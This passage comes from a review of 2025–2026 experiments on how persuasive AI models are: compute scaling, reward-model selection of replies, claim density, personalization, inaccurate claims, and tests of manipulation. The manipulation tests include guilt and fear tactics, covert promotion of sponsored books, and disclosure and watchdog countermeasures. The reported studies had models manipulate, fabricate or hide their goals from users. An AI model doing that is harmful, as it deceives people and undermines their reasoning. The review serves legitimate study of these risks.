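To find out why larger models did better, the researchers also scored messages on whether the text was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 persuaded nobody, and the effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. Once the researchers adjusted for the legibility and topic score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Small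 models seem to persuade badly mainly because they ramble or argue for the wrong side.

The two commercial models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of single messages to reach a ceiling soon. That prediction is less certain than the curve. The analysis wasn't preregistered, and models that write incoherently probably have other weaknesses too, so the score may partly reflect general ability. The score also can't distinguish between two models that both write coherently, which is the comparison that matters for future systems.

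### Conversations with models of different sizes

A conversation is harder for a model than a single message, because the model has to follow and answer what the other person writes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models persuade better in conversation in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. This is the version of the British experiments that *Science* published in December 2025, with 19 models. The three experiments involved 42,357 different people, and the figure of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they took part in.

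The researchers measured size by effective compute, an estimate of the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training. It depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has about twice the effective compute of a Qwen model with 14 billion, because Meta trained it on nearly four times as much text.

The researchers gave ten open models the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion, and used the commercial models as released. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the persuasion strategies they assigned.

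| Model | Post-training | Effective compute (10²⁴ operations) | Effect compared with control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Identical | 0.007 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Identical | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | Identical | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | Identical | 36 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's | about 2.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | OpenAI's | about 38 | 8.6 |
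| GPT-4o, March 2025 | OpenAI's | about 38 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's | about 210 | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | xAI's | about 464 | 9.1 |

The rows come from three experiments, but all three included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored between 8.4 and 8.6 points each time, so the results are roughly comparable.

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in effective compute added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). It added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among the models with identical post-training, and 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) among those that developers had post-trained themselves. Only the first fit was preregistered. The July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues has the same three slopes. In its abstract, they described the small role of size as "contrary to popular concerns", a phrase they later dropped.

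Size may still make models more persuasive, even though developers' models show no clear trend. The interval for that trend includes zero, but it also includes 1.59. The trend is based on ten estimates of seven models, and the compute figures for the commercial ones are outsiders' guesses. The figure for GPT-4.5 relies on industry insiders who put it at about ten times the compute of GPT-4. More importantly, each company post-trains its models in its own undisclosed way, which can hide the effect of size. GPT-3.5 came within a fraction of a point of the August 2024 GPT-4o with perhaps a fifteenth of its compute.

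Post-training can have a large effect even when models have the same parameter count and amount of pre-training. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters moved opinion by 6.3 points after the researchers' standard post-training, while the version post-trained by Alibaba moved it by 8.7 points.

The message study suggested that size had nearly stopped mattering, whereas the conversation experiments found steady gains, but the two studies measured size differently. In conversations, the effect rose by about 7.5 points between the smallest and largest models with identical post-training. That is roughly 2.6 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 2.9 for messages. This rough comparison doesn't support Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that conversation may bring greater returns to size than static messages do.

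The straight line may also overestimate how persuasive very large models are. For the models with identical post-training, a flexible curve predicted left-out results somewhat better than the line, but the difference wasn't significant, so the researchers kept the line. Going from the 8-billion-parameter to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model added 2.7 points for about nine times the compute, but going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 0.75 points for about six times the compute. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the gains are shrinking, but if they are, the prediction that 100 times more compute than the leading models of early 2025 would add 3.2 points is too high.

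### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two post-training methods meant to make the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters persuasive. None of the post-training discussed so far had that aim.

In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained each Llama model to imitate the AI's side of about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which is not significantly different from zero. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the person was easy to persuade, and such a conversation contains little worth copying.

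The second method used a separate reward model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations, including those that had failed to persuade, to predict how much a person's opinion would shift given the conversation so far. Each time the person sent a message in a new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment), and the software sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The Zurich team's bots on Reddit had chosen among 16 drafts in a similar way.

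Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of the two Llama models by an average of 2.32 points (interval 1.89 to 2.75), from a baseline of 7.3. Based on the fitted line for models with identical post-training, it would take about 18 times more compute to get the same gain. Fine-tuning the model first and then choosing among its replies was no better than choosing alone.

For developers' own models, the gain was only 0.63 points. It was essentially zero in the second experiment and 0.80 in the third. A simple formula helps to explain this. If the persuasive effects of the drafts have a standard deviation of $s$ points, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of $r$ with them, then sending the best-scored of $k$ drafts adds about

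$$\text{gain} \approx r \cdot s \cdot m_k$$

where $m_k$ is how far the highest of $k$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so writing more drafts soon stops helping much. The gain depends far more on how varied the drafts are. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models write more consistent replies, which would leave less to choose from.

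The method could probably do better, because all the drafts in each conversation followed the same assigned strategy, such as telling stories or giving evidence, and the reward model never chose between strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore treat their result as a lower bound.

### A small model that matched GPT-4o

The smaller Llama model gained the most from the reward model. Its effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, an increase of 51 percent. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 8.6 in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg makes the stronger claim that further training can bring even tiny models that anyone can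 download up to the level of the largest commercial systems.

That is only partly right. GPT-4.5, with no reward model, scored 11.4 points in the same experiment, well above the small Llama. The small model also relied on a version of GPT-4o, which scored its drafts at every turn. Anyone copying the method exactly would need tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion, as well as OpenAI's services, which OpenAI could refuse to provide. A small reward model trained on the same data might work nearly as well, which would make the danger more like the one the researchers describe, but they didn't report testing one.

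### Two versions of GPT-4o

The largest difference that the researchers attribute to post-training came from an ordinary update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two had about the same effective compute and differed only in post-training. The line fitted to all models rises 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so 3.50 points corresponds to $3.50/1.59 \approx 2.2$ tenfold increases, or about 160 times more compute.

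That figure is very uncertain, because small changes to the inputs alter it a lot:

| Gap between the versions | Points per tenfold compute | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 1.59 (all models) | about 160 times |
| 3.15 (without the reward model) | 1.59 | about 100 times |
| 3.50 | 1.83 (identical post-training) | about 80 times |
| 3.50 | 1.07 (low end of interval) | about 1,900 times |
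| 3.50 | 2.13 (high end of interval) | about 45 times |

The 3.50 difference combines conversations with and without the reward model, and the ordinary versions alone differed by 3.15. Even the lowest figure in the table represents a large increase in compute, so the conclusion that post-training can matter more than size is well supported. That conclusion assumes that OpenAI changed only the post-training, which outsiders can't check.

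The researchers had no part in this update, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant it to make the model better at political persuasion. OpenAI could have missed the gain in persuasiveness unless it tested each new version on people. Rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute would have treated the two versions the same. The newer version also made more inaccurate claims.

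### The most persuasive combination

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI would be if someone combined the best model, instructions, personalization and post-training from their experiments. They predicted how well each combination would do with a statistical model fitted to other parts of the data, then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how much those people's views had actually changed. Selecting the combinations by their actual results would have exaggerated the estimate, because some of them would have done well by luck.

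The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all the conditions in the analysis. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. The preprint gave 26.5 instead of 26.1, and the manuscript that *Science* accepted still gives the increase among opponents as 74.3 percent, which matches 26.5 but not 26.1.

The 500 conversations may mix several combinations, so 15.9 points may not be the score of a single system. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure) after adjusting for people's first answers, chance could shift the average of 500 people by nearly two points either way. The estimate also isn't an upper limit, because a reward model that could choose between strategies might raise it, as might any model released after the spring of 2025.

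### Newer models and the 2025 line

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the leading models of early 2025 typically moved people by 10.6 points. The 2026 contest against expert humans used six later or updated models, and in its first two studies the AI moved people by 13.9 points on average. On the 2025 trend between compute and persuasion, that 3.3-point gain would take about 120 times more compute.

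However, the two figures come from different tests. In the contest, the researchers gave every model the strategy that had worked best in 2025, which had beaten a plain instruction to persuade by 2.3 points. The conversations were also longer, and the issues were the ten on which debaters expected to argue best. Even so, the AI did no better than the 15.9 points estimated for the best 2025 combination. The contest therefore gives little reason to think that persuasiveness jumped between the two generations, though it may have risen steadily.

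Hackenburg and colleagues' main chart shows a separate estimate for each of the six models, but these estimates are a poor test of the 2025 line. The models varied between studies, so a gap between two of them may come from differences in the people they tried to persuade. There are also only six models, and developers' post-training had already hidden any trend with size among the seven in the 2025 experiments.

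The 2025 line is probably still useful for estimating how much more persuasive a model would become if a developer made it ten times bigger and changed nothing else. It is much less useful for forecasting the next commercial model, because effective compute counts only pre-training. If a company used ten times more computation for post-training, its model wouldn't move along the line at all, however much its persuasiveness changed.

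## What makes a conversation with an AI persuasive?

Post-training can make a model more persuasive without making it bigger, so the more persuasive model must be writing something different. The leading explanation is that it supplies more information. Hackenburg and colleagues reached this view in the 2025 British experiments by measuring claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. "Rents rose by 9 percent last year" would count as a claim, unlike "everyone deserves a home." GPT-4o counted the claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a test set of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

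### Eight ways to argue

In each conversation, software gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The plain one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to:

- supply plenty of facts and evidence;
- tell stories;
- show that other people agree, especially people like the listener;
- tie the position to the listener's own moral values (moral reframing);
- draw out the listener's views before arguing (deep canvassing, a method human campaigners use on doorsteps);
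- argue in the style of debates in the British Parliament;
- choose freely among all of these.

Instructing the model to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. The next-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. The result for deep canvassing is surprising, because field experiments have found that long conversations with canvassers can durably change attitudes. But the chats averaged seven turns, and a model that spends the first few asking questions has fewer left for arguing. People may also care less about being listened to by a machine than by a person.

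Instructions that produced more claims also moved people further, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The software assigned the instructions at random, so we can be confident that the information instruction caused the larger shift. We can be less confident that the claims themselves caused it, because the instruction also changes the tone and structure of what the model writes. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very uncertain (0.76, interval 0.05 to 0.99), because there are only eight instructions to compare.

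Hackenburg and colleagues also compared every combination of model, instruction, post-training and personalization. They estimated that claim density, the best single predictor they found, explains 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between these combinations, and 75 percent among models that developers had post-trained themselves.

The reward model, which chose the most promising of several drafts, made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. Most of the gain apparently came from better arguments or better wording rather than more claims.

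### The same instruction in newer models

The advantage of the information instruction has not appeared in every later test. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models argued about raising the minimum wage or about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The effects in the table are differences from a control group in the share of people who took the model's side, combined across the two issues.

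| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Overall, the information instruction was no better than the plain one. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence that it hurts GPT is fairly good, because the drop was large and appeared in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok were small compared with their standard errors and could be due to chance.

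These models may have needed less encouragement to use facts. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited everyday conversations where people wanted advice or information and nobody had asked the model to persuade. The models tried to persuade in nearly all of them, mostly with logic and quantitative evidence. If a model argues this way by default, telling it to use facts should have less effect. That would explain why the instruction made no difference, but not why GPT-5 lost nine points.

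Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations on ten strategies. People whose model made heavy use of sources and numbers changed their minds no more than others. People changed their minds more when the model suggested a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, and less when it challenged them directly. The researchers didn't randomly assign these strategies, though. A model will probably suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree, and argue hardest with someone who resists. If it also gives more evidence to people who resist, that would hide any benefit from the evidence.

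The choice of issues could also matter. Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years, so one more statistic may do little to change their minds. But many of the issues in the British experiments were probably less familiar.

### An AI at human speed

The 2026 contest against expert humans included a more direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI won because it could write so much so quickly, so in Study 2 they added a second version that had to write at about a debater's speed and length. Software held back each reply for about 92 seconds, close to the debaters' average of about 95 in Study 1, and the researchers instructed the AI to aim for about 51 words.

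The models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ the AI's average so far and $p_t$ the share of conversations already collected, the next target is

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

If the AI had averaged 60 words per message over the first half of the study and needed to match an overall average of 51, its target for the second half would have been 42. By the end, the AI's messages averaged 55 words.

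| Persuader in Study 2 | Words per message | Delay before replying | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | – |
| AI at human speed | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | under 5 | −4.1 points |

The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the restricted AI had as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations don't explain the loss.

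This experiment shows that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in a given time. It can't show that claims are the reason, because the researchers cut the length, speed and number of claims all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it possible that long, fast messages also work by leaving people little time to think of objections. Testing an AI that sent its usual 294 words after a 92-second wait would show how much speed matters by itself, and testing one that sent 294 words with few claims would show how much the claims matter.

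The researchers also cite people's ratings of their partner after the conversation as evidence that claims matter. When the AI had to write like a human, its scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each, while its scores for making people feel understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7. But people may call an argument strong because it moved them, so the lower ratings could partly be a result of the AI being less persuasive, rather than an explanation for it.

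The other evidence is that the number of claims closely tracked persuasion across the 13 human and AI conditions in Studies 1 and 2. The average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect ($R^2 = 0.89$), and it predicted differences among the human groups as well as it did among the versions of the AI. When the researchers included both claims and words, claims were the better predictor. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the gap between humans and the unrestricted AI was no longer statistically significant. However, averaging over whole conditions hides the variation between individual conversations, and 13 data points are few.

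The gains from extra claims also shrink as claims accumulate. Before coaching, the debaters made about 3 claims per conversation to the AI's 37, and the AI led by 6.0 points. If every doubling of claims adds the same amount, that is about 1.7 points per doubling:

$$\frac{6.0}{\log_2(37/3)} \approx 1.7$$

Coaching raised the number of claims debaters made by 54 percent, or about 0.6 of a doubling. The rule therefore predicts a gain of about one point, which is what the researchers measured, though that gain could be chance. The rule fails for the restricted AI, which made 12 claims to the coached debaters' 4.6 and should have beaten them by about 2.3 points, but only tied them. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that length or speed matters apart from the number of claims, or that a claim is more persuasive when a person makes it than when a model does.

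Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims would persuade better. Each claim might add a little to the case. A larger number might make it more likely that one of them is the argument this particular person is most receptive to. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. In that last case, a persuader could succeed with many weak points, and checking one or two of them would do little to reduce the effect.

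### Sounding certain

Confidence is another possible sign of a strong case. In the quiz, Claude used more words of total certainty, which linguists call maximizers, than the paid humans did. Liu and colleagues estimated that these words could explain about 1.5 points of Claude's lead of roughly 8. They used a mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

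That is a fifth of the lead, and the analysis was exploratory. There is also reason for doubt, because in the same study DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

The 2026 contest gives stronger evidence against the idea, at least for political conversations. The AI used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, fewer boosters (milder intensifiers such as "deeply") and fewer hedges such as "maybe". Adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce its lead.

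Both findings may be right. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question to convince someone that one of two answers was correct, and a person with little else to go on may reasonably treat Claude's certainty as evidence. In the contest, the AI wrote four times as much in a single message, and people had its arguments to judge.

### Does it help to know the person?

If an AI persuades by eventually finding the right argument, it should do better when it knows in advance whom it is talking to. Campaigners call tailoring messages to their audience in this way microtargeting. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used the Facebook data of some 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. Language models make it easy to write a different message for every voter.

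Personalization has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. They told the model the person's first rating and the reasons behind it, trained models on conversations that included personal information (age, gender, education, party, ideology and several other attributes), and gave that information to the reward model. Averaged over the three methods, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the studies.

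Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no clear gain from tailoring single messages to the reader. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four American political issues. Some people read a message tailored to up to nine of their own attributes, some read one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some read a generic message. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the generic one by 6.2, a difference that could be chance. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages were clearly less persuasive than the generic one, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9. Giving GPT-4 more attributes made no detectable difference.

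The researchers suggest that the best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also be inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or reduce those groups to stereotypes that put people off. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes had only half the effect of the generic message, so tailoring based on a wrong guess can be worse than not tailoring at all. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals written for the wrong kind of person also raised less than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals raised more in only one.

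Results look more favourable for messages tailored to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. But Jones and Bergen point out that these studies measured how effective people thought the advertisements were, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

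The debates by Salvi and colleagues are compatible with these findings, even though GPT-4 clearly beat humans only when it had its opponent's personal details. The fair test compares GPT-4 with and without those details, and its result was inconclusive once the researchers had corrected it. Converted roughly to a 0–100 scale, at the rate implied by the study's main result, the interval for that comparison runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of 12. The gain of 0.43 points in the British experiments, which were far larger, falls inside it.

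A profile is also less useful in a conversation, because people say what they think as they go. A model that answers someone's objections is adapting to that person, whether or not it knows their age or party. In Costello and colleagues' work on the Trump and Kirk attacks, conversations that responded to each person's own reasons worked much better than a fact sheet that was the same for everyone. Tailoring to a person's reasons may be valuable even though demographic tailoring adds little.

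Hackenburg and Margetts write in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they don't think their result rules out an advantage from AI personalization, and that they expect later experiments to find one. The profiles in these experiments consisted of a few survey answers. An assistant that had read someone's email for a year would know which colleagues they trust and what they worry about, and none of these experiments tested a persuader with that much information.

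## Can people tell when an AI is misleading them?

If an AI persuades mainly by making many claims, it matters whether the claims are true and whether people notice when they aren't. A persuader who relies on people not noticing false claims is manipulating them. Manipulation is influence through falsehood, concealment or pressure that the person would object to if they saw how it worked.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which gets around a person's ability to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as an AI covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective. A chatbot that is openly selling something but lies about the price is manipulating people under the first definition but not the second, because its objective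 isn't hidden.

No single experiment covers falsehood, pressure and concealment. Hackenburg and colleagues measured falsehood in political conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues tested pressure. Two other experiments from 2026 tested concealment, one with a shopping assistant and one with a campaign chatbot.

### More claims, and more false ones

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. A version of GPT-4o that could search the web scored each claim from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81 percent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. That threshold is lenient, because a claim that is roughly right but misleading can score above 50.

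Telling models to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive instruction, but it made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62 percent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another. GPT-4o also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. If the figures were exactly 25 and 10, a person would hear about twice as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 7.8) and about four times as many inaccurate ones (9.5 instead of 2.2).

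Other changes to the models had mixed effects on accuracy:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the August 2024 to the March 2025 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Llama models, with a reward model choosing replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 405B, told to use fabricated information instead of real evidence | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

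Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. But developers' newer models were not reliably more accurate. The share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older. The combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers predicted would persuade best made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or between six and seven. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 percent were inaccurate, or about one.

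Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors are probably a by-product of making so many claims, and that falsehood doesn't itself persuade. They point out that the model told to fabricate was no more persuasive, and that conditions with more inaccurate claims did no better after adjusting for the total number of claims. The fabrication test is weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o was more than twice as good at promoting conspiracy theories when it was allowed to invent evidence. The two results may differ because of the topics, since most policies have real evidence on both sides, while a false theory has little to draw on.

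### What people notice

In the 2026 contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's feeling that they had learned a lot and with changes of opinion.

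These are correlations, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to hear false claims. People may also accuse a partner of lying because they dislike the argument, so their answers may not show whether they spotted errors. Still, the result is plausible. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people became warier of Claude after it contradicted something they were sure of, but few people are that sure of the facts behind a policy proposal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats it as an open question whether AI systems can instil true and false beliefs equally well.

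The problem also occurs with human persuaders. Some of the models in the contest were more accurate on average than the humans, while others were far less accurate.

People seem to do badly even when they have a reason to be suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute studied 16,000 people in games of deception, where they had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, institute researcher Anna Gausen said AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets. Extracting secrets is closer to stealing a password than anything in the political experiments. But she gave no figures for how much better the AI systems were, so the claim deserves less weight than a published result.

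### Guilt, fear and false urgency

Pressure might be easier to notice than a false statistic. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. About two-thirds of them discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read cards slanted towards one side.

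Another AI model looked for the tactics, such as the use of guilt or fear, in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model that had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate.

More than tripling the rate of manipulation often made no detectable difference to the results. On policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but neither did better than the other. On investments, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing leanings, but it didn't get significantly more people to switch sides or invest their own bonus. On supplements, it got more people to switch than the other version or the cards did.

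In the policy conversations, people changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other people or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. The model chose when to use each tactic, so it may have tried guilt on people who were already resisting.

The comparison between the two versions isolates the effect of pressure, but not that of the hidden goal, which both versions had. The funds, supplements and charities were also fictitious, so no one stood to lose much. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the research, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in this setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company has nonetheless added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to track dangerous capabilities.

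Indian participants' results also differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the large persuasion experiments recruit in Britain and America, so their results may not hold for much of the world.

### Sponsored books

Advertising gives companies an ordinary reason to hide an AI's purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

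Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
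| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time, and talking to a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told it to promote particular books. Its influence was then very large. Only 22.3 percent of people in that condition noticed any bias, though those who did usually identified the promoted books correctly.

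The model rarely made things up. It warned people about the unsponsored books or described them flatly, and both were better predictors than praise of whether people chose a sponsored book. Fact-checking would find little wrong with the flat descriptions, because a dull description of a good novel can be accurate.

Telling the model to hide its purpose roughly halved its influence, measured against random choice, apparently because it then wrote more evenly about the books. So persuading people trades off somewhat against staying unnoticed. But people who used the covert chatbot still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

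The "Sponsored" label lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A rough interval runs from 12.5 points lower to 1 point higher, so the label may have helped a little. The researchers tested the label in February 2026 on different people from the January participants who saw no label, so differences between the two samples could have hidden or exaggerated its effect.

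The study came close to testing whether people would object to the steering. Participants could trade their book for a dollar, and the researchers offered the trade again after revealing which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 points among people whose chatbot had promoted books and by 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. About 35 percent had kept the book at first, so roughly one in seven of those in the chatbot group gave it up. Salvi and colleagues infer that the models had genuinely convinced the rest. But about two-thirds of participants had preferred the dollar from the start, so most didn't care much which book they got, and people may be easy to steer when they don't care.

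### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. The study recruited 1,500 British adults to talk with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The model was given the information instruction from the 2025 British experiments, which also told it not to reveal its goal.

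Agreement with the policy rose by 12.6 points among participants who saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it gave them little new information, since at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI.

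A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their agreement rose by only 6.3 points. They thought of more counterarguments, judged the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They also wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no disclosure, so the smaller effect didn't come from leaving early.

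The experiment had no group that chatted about something neutral, so these figures may include some drift, meaning opinion change that would have happened without the AI's persuasion. If, for illustration, two points of each rise were drift, the disclosure would have cut the effect by about 60 percent instead of half. The 60 policies were also ones on which AI had been effective at persuading people in the past.

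This disclosure did much more than the warning in the bookshop. One reason may be that it quoted an instruction to deceive, while a "Sponsored" label shows only that someone has paid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's side, its method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which mattered. People might also get used to such notices, as they have with cookie banners. And the notices work only if someone knows the chatbot's purpose and reports it honestly. A misaligned AI's goal might not appear in its instructions, in which case quoting them would falsely reassure people.

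A separate program could watch a conversation for manipulation without knowing the chatbot's goal. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested one on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot's script included manipulative messages, such as ones that flattered the user or favoured a brand. Participants could flag these messages, but 80 percent of participants never flagged any. They followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations without help, and 53.7 percent when the program warned them as soon as it detected manipulation.

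The warnings didn't make people significantly better at flagging manipulation, so people may resist it without being able to identify it. People flagged the chatbot's pretence of human feelings more often than any other tactic, but still followed 73.3 percent of the recommendations that came with it. Asking people to write a response to each warning didn't help, and explaining the tactics beforehand didn't significantly reduce compliance. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either of these changes, and the 18-point reduction may be an overestimate.

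## How long do changed minds stay changed?

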